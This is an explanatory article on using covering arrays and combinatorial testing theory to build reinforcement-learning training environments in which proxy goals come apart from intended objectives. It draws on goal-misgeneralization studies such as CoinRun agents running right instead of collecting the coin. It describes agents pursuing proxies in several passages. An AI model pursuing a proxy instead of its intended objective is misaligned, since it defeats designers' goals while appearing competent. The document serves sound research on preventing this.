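# Using covering arrays to design training environments that break proxy correlations

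## What is a proxy correlation, and what is a covering array?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding some outcomes. The designer chooses the reward to match the intended objective, the goal the agent is meant to pursue. A proxy is a different goal or rule that agrees with the intended objective on all or most of the training data. This agreement is called a proxy correlation, and it means the agent earns the same or nearly the same reward whichever of the two it learns.

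Covering arrays come from software testing. They are tables that select a small number of test cases from a very large number of possible ones, so that every combination of settings of any two features (or any three, or more) appears in at least one test. A designer could use a covering array to decide which variations of a training environment to build, so that no proxy matches the intended objective throughout training.

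### The coin at the right-hand end

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a proxy instead of the intended objective. It differs from more familiar failures, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

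The agents learned the wrong thing even though they trained on varied levels. CoinRun comes from Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates the levels, and Procgen's makers built it to push agents towards robust generalization. Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

What sort? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, answer with a definition. Their example is a mouse in a maze, where the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

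argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_true(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, π ranges over policies, and V is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the cheese is in the corner, the condition holds for any arrangement of walls, and training on that level never penalizes a mouse for heading to the corner. Even ten million such levels would provide no evidence against the proxy.

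A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable return under the true goal by more than a chosen margin. Suppose the mouse is in an open room with two equally short routes to the corner, and the cheese lies on one of them. A corner-seeking mouse could take either route, so it may or may not pick up the cheese. The level therefore only *possibly* distinguishes the two goals, to use Abdel Sadek and colleagues' word.

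Domain randomization, the usual way to add variety, trains on environments drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It doesn't help if the distribution never produces a distinguishing level, and it may not help if such levels are very rare. But Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often when even a small share of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

That remedy is harder to see before somebody has named the proxy. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments before concluding that their agents were moving right rather than towards a tall wall. In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed anywhere in a maze. When they then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Varying the line's position did not prevent this, because its colour and shape had always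 appeared together in training, so an agent meant to seek the line could learn to seek yellow instead.

### Factors, values and a table with four rows

We can describe training environments, including the maze with the yellow line, by their factors. A factor is a property of an environment or training example that the designer can set, such as the colour of an object or the length of a prompt. Each factor has finitely many values. (Statisticians call these "levels", but here a level is a stage of the video game.) A configuration is a choice of one value for each factor. The maze's factors were colour (yellow or red) and shape (line or gem), which allow four configurations, and the training levels contained only one of them.

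A generator can produce thousands of levels from one configuration by filling in the terrain and the enemies at random.

Now imagine a variant of CoinRun with three factors. The coin lies either at the right-hand end or on a ledge halfway along, where an agent that simply runs past won't touch it. A tall post stands in one of the same two places. The background shows either sky or a cave. Write 0 for the first value of each factor and 1 for the second, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. Here are four of them:

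| Configuration | Coin | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right end | right end | sky |
| 011 | right end | ledge | cave |
| 101 | ledge | right end | cave |
| 110 | ledge | ledge | sky |

For any two of the three factor columns, each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 appears in at least one row. This makes the table a covering array of strength 2.

A covering array has strength t if, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. The two rows 000 and 111 form a covering array of strength 1, since every value of every factor appears in some row. But the coin and the post are in the same place in both rows, so an agent could learn "go to the post" and still get full points.

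In general, a covering array of strength t is a set of configurations in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, write CAN(t, k, v) for the smallest number of configurations, or rows, needed for k factors with v values each. In the toy game, CAN(2, 3, 2) = 4, because any two columns must include four pairs of values, which takes at least four rows.

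The table keeps only the rows that contain an even number of 1s. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011) show in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* that this rule gives strength k − 1 for any number k of two-valued factors, because whatever values k − 1 of the entries take, exactly one value of the remaining entry makes the count even. The rule keeps half of all configurations, which is inefficient when k is large. For a fixed strength, there are far smaller arrays, whose size grows only with the logarithm of k.

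In the four-row table each pair appears not just at least once but exactly once. It is therefore also an orthogonal array, an array in which every combination of values of any t factors appears equally often. With a fourth two-valued factor the two notions come apart. The five rows

0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110

contain every pair of values in every pair of columns, but 11 appears twice each time and the other pairs once. A balanced table needs a number of rows divisible by four. Four rows would show each pair exactly once, and Lawrence and colleagues note that two-valued arrays of that kind exist only for t or t + 1 factors, so here for at most three. The smallest orthogonal array for four factors has eight rows.

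The small table removes every perfect correlation between two factors, but with only four rows it has to leave one among all three. Its first two columns determine the third: the background is a cave exactly when the coin and the post are apart. Lin and Stufken, in *Orthogonal Arrays*, describe such factors as aliased, which looks a lot like an older name for a proxy correlation. An experimenter who runs only these rows cannot tell the effect of the background from the joint effect of the coin and the post.

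### From field trials to software tests

R. A. Fisher and his contemporaries developed methods for planning agricultural experiments in the 1920s. C. R. Rao described orthogonal arrays in the 1940s, and Bush named them in 1950. An orthogonal array lets an experimenter vary many factors at once without running every combination.

Mandl (1985), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares*, applied the method to software. He was writing tests for Ada compilers, and one test compared letters whose order the programmer had redefined as S, P, M, R. The test had four factors with four values each: the left letter, the right letter, the comparison operator, and which sides, if any, were variables rather than literal letters. This makes 256 possible cases. Mandl used 16, chosen so that every pair of values from any two factors appears exactly once.

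Mandl chose the letters so that the programmer's order would agree with alphabetical order for some pairs and disagree for others. A faulty compiler that compares letters alphabetically will correctly put P before R and M before R, but will get the other four pairs wrong. Alphabetical order is in effect a proxy for the programmer's order, and a test that used only P and R, or only M and R, would not detect the fault.

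Keizo Tatsumi relaxed the requirement from "equally often" to "at least once" in 1987, according to Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012) in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*. Balance helps an experimenter estimate the size of an effect, but a tester mostly wants to know whether a bug exists, and one failing test shows that it does. Tatsumi also insisted that a test suite must leave out impossible combinations, such as Internet Explorer running on Linux, which is hard to do with an orthogonal array.

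Dropping the balance requirement also reduces the number of rows needed. For four two-valued factors and one three-valued factor, Kacker and colleagues give a covering array of strength 2 with six rows. Lin and Stufken give an orthogonal array for the same case with twelve rows, although Kacker and colleagues write that none fits.

*The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a tool built around covering designs at the telephone research company Bellcore. Its introductory example has four factors that describe a telephone call (type of call, who pays, how the caller's phone connects, and what happens to the call), each with three values, so there are 81 possible tests. A tester who starts from a default call and changes one factor at a time can try every value in nine tests. Those tests cover only 30 of the 54 pairs of values, because the default call contains six pairs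 and each of the eight changes adds three new ones. Nine better-chosen tests cover all 54. The comparison matters for training environments because changing one thing at a time from a default is a natural way to add variety to a game.

Mathematicians had meanwhile reached the same objects without considering software. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, traces them back to work by Marczewski and Rényi on what they called qualitative independence. Two yes-or-no properties are qualitatively independent if all four combinations of them occur: both, neither, and each without the other. As Lawrence and colleagues explain, knowing whether a thing has one property then doesn't tell you whether it has the other. A covering array of strength 2 with two-valued factors is a table in which every pair of columns is qualitatively independent. This is a weak form of independence,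 since it only prevents you from predicting one column's value from the other's with certainty. But the agents in CoinRun could predict the coin's location with certainty, because it was always at the right-hand end.

### Choosing configurations so that proxies fail

The proposal is to treat each candidate proxy as a function of the factors. For every configuration, the designer works out what the intended objective and the proxy each recommend. A distinguishing configuration for a proxy is one in which pursuing that proxy gives a worse result under the intended objective. In the toy game, 101 is a distinguishing configuration for "go right" because the coin is on the ledge and an agent at the right-hand end has missed it. The designer then trains the agent on a set of configurations that contains at least one distinguishing configuration for each proxy.

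A designer who could list all the proxies might pick training environments by hand. With a covering array, a list of factors may be enough. If some combination of values of t factors always exposes a proxy, regardless of the values of the other factors, then an array of strength t must contain a row that exposes it. The designer doesn't need to know which t factors those are. Lin and Stufken point to the same advantage for experimenters, who don't know beforehand which few of their factors will matter.

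Proxies can be divided into two kinds, though neither label here is standard. A substitute proxy ignores the factors that the objective depends on. For example, "go right" ignores the coin's position, and rows 101 and 110 expose it. A conditional proxy follows the objective except in certain contexts, for example "get the coin under open sky, but go right in caves". It goes wrong only when the background is a cave and the coin is on the ledge, a pair that appears in row 101.

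Abdel Sadek and colleagues prefer a method in which an adversary keeps choosing levels that maximize the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable return. As long as the agent ignores the true goal, those levels will include distinguishing ones. Unlike a covering array, this method needs no list of factors, but a covering array gives the designer the configurations before training starts. With either method, the designer must be able to build the distinguishing environments and must have a reward that is still correct in them.

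Combinatorics guarantees that the table contains the distinguishing rows, and the CoinRun experiments show that distinguishing levels can change what an agent learns. It is still an inference that training on a covering array would prevent goal misgeneralization, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries it. In software testing, running a row once is enough to reveal a crash, but a neural network learns by many small adjustments, so one row among many may hardly change it.

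The guarantee also covers only the factors on the list, and only combinations of no more factors than the array's strength. An agent that goes right in caves where the post stands on the ledge, and gets the coin everywhere else, errs only in configuration 111. The four-row table leaves out 111, so this agent would earn full reward on every row.

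## How many configurations does a covering array need?

The four-row table leaves out configuration 111. To include it, the designer of the toy game needs strength 3, which means building all eight configurations because there are only three factors. With more factors, strength 3 can require far fewer than all the configurations. For example, ten two-valued factors allow 1,024 configurations, but 12 of them are enough to show every combination of values of any three factors.

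A covering array needs at least v^t rows, because any t factors have v^t combinations of values and each row contains only one of them. But each row covers one combination for every set of t factors at once, so a few well-chosen rows can cover many combinations. A row with ten entries, for example, covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. The minimum number of rows is still unknown for most values of t, k and v.

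### The case with an exact answer

Mathematicians have a complete formula for pairs of two-valued factors. Katona, Kleitman and Spencer were among several people who found it independently around 1970. The smallest array of strength 2 for k two-valued factors has N rows, where N is the smallest number that satisfies

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up.

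| Rows | Largest number of two-valued factors |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 10 | 126 |
| 12 | 462 |
| 14 | 1,716 |

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to build a covering array with an even number of rows. With ten rows, for example, there are C(10, 5) = 252 columns with five 0s and five 1s. They form 126 pairs of opposites, where one column has a 0 wherever the other has a 1. Keeping one column from each pair gives a covering array for 126 factors.

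To see why, take any two of the columns, A and B. If no row has a 1 in both, then B has a 0 in all five rows where A has a 1. Since B has only five 0s, it must be the opposite of A, and the recipe never keeps both. If no row has a 1 in A and a 0 in B, then B has its five 1s in the same rows as A, so the columns are identical, which the recipe also rules out. The other two pairs of values work the same way.

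Ten rows can cover at most 126 factors. Lawrence and colleagues describe the proof, which adds the opposite of each of the k columns, with 0s and 1s swapped, and treats each of the resulting 2k columns as the set of rows where it has a 1. None of these sets can contain another, because if A's set lay inside B's, no row would have a 1 in A and a 0 in B, as the array requires. Sperner's lemma allows at most C(10, 5) = 252 subsets of ten things when none contains another, so 2k is at most 252 and k is at most 126. The proof is harder when the number of rows is odd.

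The array that fits 126 factors is also essentially unique. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) shows that any two arrays with the maximum number of columns can be made identical by reordering rows and columns and swapping 0s and 1s within columns.

### Higher strengths

Nobody has a comparable formula for strength 3 or above. For ten two-valued factors, Lawrence and colleagues gave these sizes in 2011, with a range where they knew only bounds:

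| Strength | Smallest number of rows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 48–56 |
| 6 | 96–116 |

The doubling has a simple cause. Pick one factor and sort the rows by its value. Within each group, the rows must cover every combination of any t − 1 of the remaining factors, or some combination of t values would be missing from the whole array. There are v groups, so

CAN(t, k, v) ≥ v × CAN(t − 1, k − 1, v)

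Software testers often aim for strengths of four to six because no failures involving more than six factors have been found, according to NIST's page *Combinatorial testing*. The page calls coverage of all five-way or six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive".

Exact values at these strengths have been slow to establish. Mathematicians have known since 1993 of a strength-3 array that covers 20 two-valued factors in 18 rows, but they could not rule out 17 rows for 17 or more factors. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, settled the question by showing that any such 17-row array would have to be nearly balanced. The rows where a given factor is 0 must cover all pairs of values among the other 16 factors, which takes at least 8 rows by the exact formula. The same holds for the value 1, so each value appears 8 or 9 times in every column.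 Similar arguments show that each pair of values appears between 2 and 7 times and each triple between 1 and 6 times.

Hiess and Kampel then searched every array within those limits, which took a single processor thread about 12,284 hours, or 512 days. They found three essentially different arrays for 16 factors and none for 17. The minimum is therefore 18 rows for 17 to 20 factors. By the sorting argument, strength 4 with 18 factors needs at least 36 rows, and an earlier computer search had already produced an array of that size. Together, these results gave five new exact values. A designer could have used all five arrays before the proof, since in practice a small array is useful whether or not anyone can prove it is the smallest.

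### A bound from random tables

A general upper bound comes from a method by Stein, Lovász and Johnson, which Sarkar and Colbourn apply to covering arrays. The method starts with a table of N rows, with each entry chosen independently and uniformly at random from the v values.

Take one particular combination of t values, such as "coin on the ledge and cave background". A given row shows it with probability 1/v^t, so all N rows miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. There are C(k, t) ways to choose the t factors and v^t combinations for each choice. Averages add up even when the events depend on each other, so the expected number of uncovered combinations is

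C(k, t) × v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N

Suppose this is less than 1. A table can only have a whole number of uncovered combinations, and some table must do at least as well as the average, so at least one table leaves none uncovered. A covering array with N rows therefore exists whenever

N > ln[C(k, t) × v^t] / ln[v^t / (v^t − 1)]

The denominator is close to 1/v^t, so the bound is roughly v^t × ln[C(k, t) × v^t]. Since C(k, t) × v^t is at most (kv)^t, the logarithm is at most t × ln(kv). The number of rows needed therefore grows no faster than the logarithm of k when t and v stay fixed. It also can't grow more slowly, because N rows allow only v^N different columns, and all k columns must differ, since two identical columns would leave some pair of values uncovered.

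The same formula shows how well plain random sampling does. With 126 two-valued factors there are 7,875 pairs of factors and 31,500 pairs of values. Ten random rows leave about 1,770 of these uncovered on average, while the ten constructed rows leave none. With 36 random rows the average is still just above 1, and with 37 it falls to 0.75. With 53 rows it is below 0.01, so the chance that anything at all is missing is less than 1%. Higher strengths take more:

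| Strength | Combinations to cover | Random rows that leave fewer than one uncovered on average | Random rows that cover everything with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31,500 | 37 | 53 |
| 3 | 2,604,000 | 111 | 146 |
| 4 | 160,146,000 | 293 | 365 |
| 6 | about 315 billion | 1,682 | 1,974 |

These numbers are small by the standards of procedural generation. A generator that set 126 two-valued factors by independent coin flips would almost certainly cover every pair within its first 53 configurations and every six-way combination within its first 2,000. If configurations are easy to produce, a designer with such a generator hardly needs a covering array to make each combination appear at least once. The array is more useful when each configuration takes manual work, such as writing a new reward function or checking a new kind of level.

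The calculation also assumes that values are equally likely and independent, which many generators don't guarantee. If two factors each have a value that comes up 1% of the time, the two values appear together in one configuration out of 10,000, and it takes about 46,000 draws to see them together with 99% probability. If the generator always varies two factors together, as CoinRun did by placing the coin at the end of every level, no number of draws will separate them. A designer should therefore check that the generator sets its factors independently before deciding how many configurations to use.

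### Tighter bounds

Random rows become inefficient as the array nears completion. Each new row covers, on average, a fraction 1/v^t of the combinations still missing. Once fewer than v^t remain, a random row therefore covers less than one on average, whereas a row constructed to include a missing combination always covers at least one.

Sarkar and Colbourn turn this observation into a two-stage method that starts with a table of random rows, then adds one row for each combination the table misses. Their example has 54 three-valued factors and strength 6, which makes 18,828,003,285 combinations. The one-stage bound is 17,236 rows. With two stages, 12,402 random rows leave at most 760 combinations uncovered, and 760 more rows cover those, for a total of 13,162. The smallest array for this case in the published tables had 17,197 rows. In general, the two-stage bound is about v^t × ln C(k, t)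 + v^t.

The method is also practical because a program never needs to store a list of 18.8 billion items. It only has to count the combinations left uncovered after the first stage, and if there are too many, it can draw another random table. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, a follow-up from 2016, applies such methods to strengths 5 and 6 with roughly 20 to 80 factors and reports many arrays smaller than the best previously known.

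Another improvement uses the Lovász local lemma, which applies to bad events that mostly don't affect each other. In a random table, coverage of one set of factors is independent of coverage of any set that shares no factor with it. Suppose each bad event has probability at most p and depends on at most d of the others. The lemma guarantees a nonzero chance that none of them happens if e × p × (d + 1) ≤ 1, where e is about 2.718.

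Here the bad event is that a particular set of t factors lacks at least one of its v^t combinations. Its probability is at most v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N. It depends only on sets that share a factor with it, and there are fewer than t × C(k, t − 1) of those. The earlier argument had to rule out failures in all C(k, t) sets, a number that grows like k^t, whereas d grows only like k^(t − 1). After taking logarithms, the bound for large k falls from

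t × ln k / ln[v^t / (v^t − 1)] to (t − 1) × ln k / ln[v^t / (v^t − 1)]

This halves the bound at strength 2 but reduces it by only a sixth at strength 6. Godbole, Skipper and Sunley published the improved bound in 1996. The lemma proves only that an array exists, but a later algorithm by Moser and Tardos constructs one. It fills the table at random and checks the sets of factors in order. When it finds a set with a missing combination, it refills those columns at random and starts checking again. The expected number of refills is manageable.

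For strength 4 with two values, the local lemma gives an upper bound of about 32.22 × log₂ k rows. Yuan, Koch and Godbole (2014), in *Covering Array Bounds Using Analytical Techniques*, reduce this to 27.32 × log₂ k by drawing only columns with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The best lower bound in Lawrence and colleagues' survey is 6.81 × log₂ k, so the true figure for large k could be as little as a quarter of the upper bound. Francetić and Stevens (2015), in *Asymptotic size of covering arrays*, note that the exact multiple of log₂ k is known only for strength 2, where it is v/2.

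### Factors are cheap, values and strength are expensive

The number of rows grows as log k but roughly as v^t, so adding a factor requires far fewer extra rows than adding values to the factors or raising the strength. At strength 3, going from 10 two-valued factors to 20 raises the minimum from 12 rows to 18. At strength 2, the four three-valued factors in Cohen and colleagues' telephone example took nine tests, and 40 such factors take only 21, although they allow about 1.2 × 10^19 configurations.

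A designer can therefore include factors that probably don't matter. This is useful when nobody knows what the proxy will be, since adding another background colour or sound effect to the list may not require any more rows. At strength 2, a design with 100 two-valued factors needs ten rows, and ten rows are enough for up to 126 such factors.

Adding values to each factor, by contrast, requires many more rows. In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) needed 15 rows to cover all pairs of ten factors with three values each, and 151 rows when each factor had ten values. The rows increased about tenfold for slightly more than three times as many values, because with ten factors the v² minimum dominates. The number of rows is proportional to v, as in the formula v/2 × log₂ k, only when the number of factors is enormous.

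It therefore makes sense to divide a continuous property such as prompt length into three bands rather than ten. However, the array then guarantees only that each band appears, so it may not expose a proxy that depends on differences within a band.

When factors have different numbers of values, the minimum number of rows is at least the product of the t largest numbers. Yang and colleagues tested their program on nine factors with 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2 values, which allow 3,628,800 configurations. Pairwise coverage requires 90 rows for the two largest factors alone. The program covered every pair of values in 91 rows, so the other seven factors added only one. A designer who needs a smaller array should start by cutting values from the largest factors.

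### How programs build the arrays

Most programs build a good array rather than the smallest one. No program constructs every kind of small optimal array, so *Optimal qudit overlapping tomography and optimal measurement order*, a 2026 paper on quantum measurement, uses near-optimal arrays from a standard algorithm for its experiments.

One common approach builds the array one row at a time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever rows are already in place, some new row covers at least 1/v² of the remaining pairs. Finding the best next row is computationally hard, so their AETG system generates 50 candidates and keeps the one that covers the most new pairs. For each candidate, it first sets the factor value that appears in the most uncovered pairs. It then goes through the other factors in random order, giving each the value that forms the most new pairs with those already set. Running the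 procedure with 50 different random seeds and keeping the smallest array sometimes reduces the number of rows by another 10 to 20%.

The density algorithm of Bryce and Colbourn also works row by row but makes no random choices. For each entry, it calculates how many combinations would remain uncovered on average if the rest of the row were random, and it picks the value with the lowest average. Each finished row therefore covers at least as many new combinations as a random row would on average, so the array always meets the Stein–Lovász–Johnson bound and is usually smaller in practice. But the program has to keep track of every uncovered combination, which the two-stage method avoids.

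IPOG, developed by Lei, Kacker, Kuhn and others, starts from an array for the first few factors and adds a column for each remaining factor in turn. It fills in the new factor's value in each existing row to cover as many new combinations as it can, then appends rows to cover the remaining combinations. The same two steps can extend an existing table, so IPOG suits a designer who thinks of a new factor halfway through a project.

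The programs differ less from one another than from random sampling. The figures below are for ten factors. The minimum and the random rows follow from the formulas above, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues. PICT is Microsoft's row-by-row tool, and SeqTG is Yang and colleagues' program, which solves an exact optimization problem for each new row.

| Values per factor | v² minimum | SeqTG | PICT | IPOG | Random rows that leave fewer than one pair uncovered on average |
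|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 51 |
| 5 | 25 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 173 |
| 10 | 100 | 151 | 170 | 176 | 837 |

On larger problems, with 30 factors of 2 to 30 values each, SeqTG's arrays were typically only 2.5% smaller than PICT's. When Yang and colleagues kept 80% of PICT's rows and optimized the rest, the median run took about an hour and a half, and the arrays had 2.9% fewer rows on average. A free row-by-row tool is probably good enough for training environments, where a few extra configurations seldom matter.

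Stopping before every pair is covered would save much more. Yang and colleagues tested two tools, PICT and Jenny, and found that the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the rows. But an array that covers only 90% of pairs doesn't guarantee that a given proxy fails, since the pair that exposes it may be among the missing 10%.

A designer who already suspects a proxy can add a distinguishing configuration by hand instead of relying on the general guarantee. AETG accepts such configurations as seed rows, which it includes unchanged before covering the remaining pairs. It can also cover a few important factors at a higher strength than the rest.

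Many tools can also leave out impossible combinations, though this may add rows. In Cohen and colleagues' telephone example, ruling out international calls to free 800 numbers raises the total from nine tests to ten. Excluding combinations also makes the smallest array harder to find. Serra and colleagues note that once some pairs of values are forbidden, even the two-valued pairwise case becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is likely to exist, and the exact formula no longer applies. Many papers state that finding the smallest covering array is NP-complete in general, but Lawrence and colleagues point out that the usual citations prove this only for different problems.

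## What strength is needed to tell a proxy from the intended objective?

Raising the strength by one multiplies the number of rows by at least about v, so a designer wants the lowest strength that still distinguishes the likely proxies from the objective. That strength depends on how many factors the objective and the proxies use.

### Goals as functions of the factors

We can treat a goal as a function that takes a configuration and returns the outcome that meets the goal. In the toy game with the coin, the post and the background, "get the coin" returns 0 (finish at the right-hand end) when the coin is at the right-hand end and 1 (finish on the ledge) when the coin is on the ledge. "Go right" always returns 0.

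A factor is relevant to a function if changing that factor alone can change the output. Learning theorists call a function with at most d relevant factors a d-junta. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) defines the term for two-valued factors. The objective "get the coin" is a 1-junta, however many background colours and sound effects the game has.

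Suppose the objective has *a* relevant factors, the proxy has *b*, and the two disagree in some configuration. If we change a factor relevant to neither, both outputs stay the same, so they still disagree. The disagreement therefore depends on the values of at most *a* + *b* factors, so an array of strength *a* + *b* must contain a row where the two disagree.

Factors that the objective and the proxy share count only once, so a lower strength is sometimes enough:

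| Proxy in the toy game | Factors relevant to the proxy | Factors relevant to the proxy or the objective | Sufficient strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | none | coin | 1 |
| Go to the post | post | coin, post | 2 |
| Get the coin under open sky, go right in caves | coin, background | coin, background | 2 |
| Go to the post under open sky, and to the other place in caves | post, background | coin, post, background | 3 |
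| Go right in caves where the post is on the ledge, otherwise get the coin | coin, post, background | coin, post, background | 3 |

The argument assumes that only one outcome earns full reward in each configuration. Otherwise, pursuing a proxy can earn full reward by chance, as when a mouse heading for the corner passes the cheese on the way.

### Where pairwise coverage fails

In each row of the four-row table (000, 011, 101 and 110), the third entry is the exclusive-or of the first two, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Likewise, the first entry, which gives the coin's position, is the exclusive-or of the second and third, and the second is the exclusive-or of the first and third.

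This is why the fourth proxy in the table needs strength 3. An agent that heads for the post under open sky and for the other place in caves reaches the coin in all four rows without having to look at it.

Using many more rows doesn't necessarily help. A game might have 20 two-valued factors, including these three, and its designer might build every configuration in which the coin, post and background entries contain an even number of 1s. That makes 524,288 configurations, half of all possible ones. They include every combination of values of any two factors, but the proxy still earns full reward in every configuration.

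The same construction works for larger a and b. Let the objective be the exclusive-or of a factors and the proxy the exclusive-or of b others, where the exclusive-or of several entries is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two agree whenever the a + b entries contain an even number of 1s. These configurations include every combination of values of any a + b − 1 factors, so they form an array of strength a + b − 1, and the proxy matches the objective on all of them. Therefore, no strength below a + b is enough for every possible objective and proxy.

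### When nobody can write down the objective

Sometimes a designer can judge each configuration but can't state the rule behind the judgements. A tester of a trained agent has a similar problem, because the tester doesn't know the agent's rule and can only observe its behaviour on chosen configurations.

Learning theorists call this problem exact learning from membership queries. A learner chooses configurations, receives the function's value for each, and must work out the whole function. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) studies the problem for d-juntas with two-valued factors. Bshouty and Costa call a two-valued covering array of strength d a universal set.

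A proof credited to Damaschke shows that the learner needs a covering array of strength d. Suppose the chosen configurations leave out some combination of d values, and the answer is 0 every time. The function could be 0 everywhere, or 1 for the missing combination and 0 otherwise. Both functions are d-juntas and fit all the answers.

Strength d is necessary, but it may not be sufficient. In the four-row table, the coin's position and the exclusive-or of the post and the background are both 2-juntas, and they have the same value in every row. Strength 2d is always sufficient, by the a + b argument with a = b = d. Damaschke also found the exact condition, which lies between strength d and strength 2d.

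Suppose two functions f and g have d relevant factors each. We fix the values of any factors they share. We then draw a dot on the left for each combination of values of the factors that only f uses, and a dot on the right for each combination of values of the factors that only g uses. Each configuration with the fixed shared values matches one dot on each side, and we join those two dots with a line.

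If f and g agree in every configuration, each line joins two dots with the same output. If the lines connect all the dots into one piece, all the outputs must be the same, so f and g are identical for those shared values. If the dots form more than one piece, we can give one piece the output 1 and the others 0, which produces two different functions that agree in every configuration. A set of configurations therefore identifies every d-junta exactly when the dots form a single piece for every choice of factors and shared values. Damaschke calls such a set a d-wise bipartite connected family.

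In the toy game, let f use the coin and the post, let g use the post and the background, and fix the post at the right-hand end. There are two dots on each side, but the four-row table gives only two lines, from rows 000 and 101. Connecting four dots takes at least three lines, so the learner needs at least three rows for each position of the post, or six in total. The six rows other than 000 and 111 meet the condition for every choice of factors, so they are enough to identify any function of at most two of the three factors.

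For k factors, Bshouty and Costa prove that a constant times d × 2^d × log k configurations are enough to identify the function. The general upper bound for an array of strength d has the same form, whereas strength 2d requires at least 4^d rows. So identifying the function may take only a constant factor more rows than covering its combinations.

The proof adds one row at a time. For each choice of factors and shared values, it counts the number of pieces the dots form, minus one. The total over all choices starts at no more than (2k)^(2d), and there is always a new row that reduces it by at least a fraction 1/2^(d+1). After d × 2^(d+2) × ln(2k) rows, the total is less than 1, so it must be zero because it is a whole number. With 126 factors, this gives 177 rows for d = 2 and 531 for d = 3, compared with random-row bounds of 293 for strength 4 and 1,682 for strength 6.

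A lower strength may be enough if the learner knows the function's form. A conjunction returns 1 only when certain factors all have particular values, as in "open the chest if it is red, locked and underground". Bshouty shows that an array of strength d + 1 identifies any conjunction of at most d factors. In the rows where the output is 1, each relevant factor has the same value throughout, while every other factor takes both of its values.

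Software testers have a related problem when they need to know which combination of values made a test fail. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) gives the example of a shopping app with four factors: total price, shipping address, shipping method and payment method. If the app fails whenever the price is $50 and the address is domestic, two of the 12 tests in a strength-2 array fail. But six pairs of values appear only in those two tests, so the tester can't tell which pair caused the failures.

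Jin and colleagues prove that a covering array of strength t + m can identify up to m faulty combinations of t values each. To show that a combination is not faulty, the tester needs a row that contains it and none of the faulty ones. That row must fix the combination's t values and at most one conflicting value for each faulty combination, or t + m values in total. If a trained agent fails on just one pair of values, strength 3 is enough to find the pair.

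### Choosing configurations one at a time

So far the learner has chosen all the configurations in advance. A learner who sees each answer before choosing the next configuration can find relevant factors by binary search. Bshouty describes a method of Damaschke's in which the learner starts with an array of strength d and looks for two rows with different outputs. The learner then takes one row, changes half of the factors on which the two rows differ to their values in the other row, and checks which row's output the new configuration matches. Each such query halves the set of factors that must contain a relevant one, so with 126 factors the learner finds one after at most seven more queries.

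The learner then looks for two rows that agree on all the relevant factors found so far but have different outputs, and repeats the search. When no such rows remain, the learner has found all the relevant factors and can read the function from the array. In total, the learner makes one query for each row of the array plus about d × log₂ k more.

Choosing configurations adaptively doesn't by itself remove the need for the array. If every answer is 0, the learner must keep asking until the configurations cover every combination of any d values, as in Damaschke's proof.

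Adaptive choice helps much more if the learner also chooses configurations at random and accepts a small chance of failure. The first stage then needs to cover only the combinations of the relevant factors, even though the learner doesn't yet know which those are. With d = 3, 51 random rows contain all eight combinations of the three relevant factors with 99% probability, however many other factors there are. Covering the combinations of every set of three among 126 factors with the same probability takes 146 random rows. Adding three binary searches of up to seven queries each to the 51 rows gives a total of at most 72, compared with the 531 rows that guarantee success when the learner must choose them all in advance.

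Bshouty and Costa prove that this gain requires adaptive choice. If the learner chooses all the configurations in advance, the number needed still grows at least as fast as 2^d × log k, even if the choices are random. With choices that are both adaptive and random, they reduce the number to O(d × log k + 2^d × log(1/δ)), where δ, the chance of failure, is at most 1/d.

A tester may want to know only whether an agent's rule is close to a d-junta, not which one. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) describes an adaptive test by Blais that distinguishes d-juntas from functions that differ from every d-junta in at least a fraction ε of configurations. The test uses O(d × log d + d/ε) queries regardless of the total number of factors, so it could be a quick first check on a trained agent.

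### When the designer knows the objective

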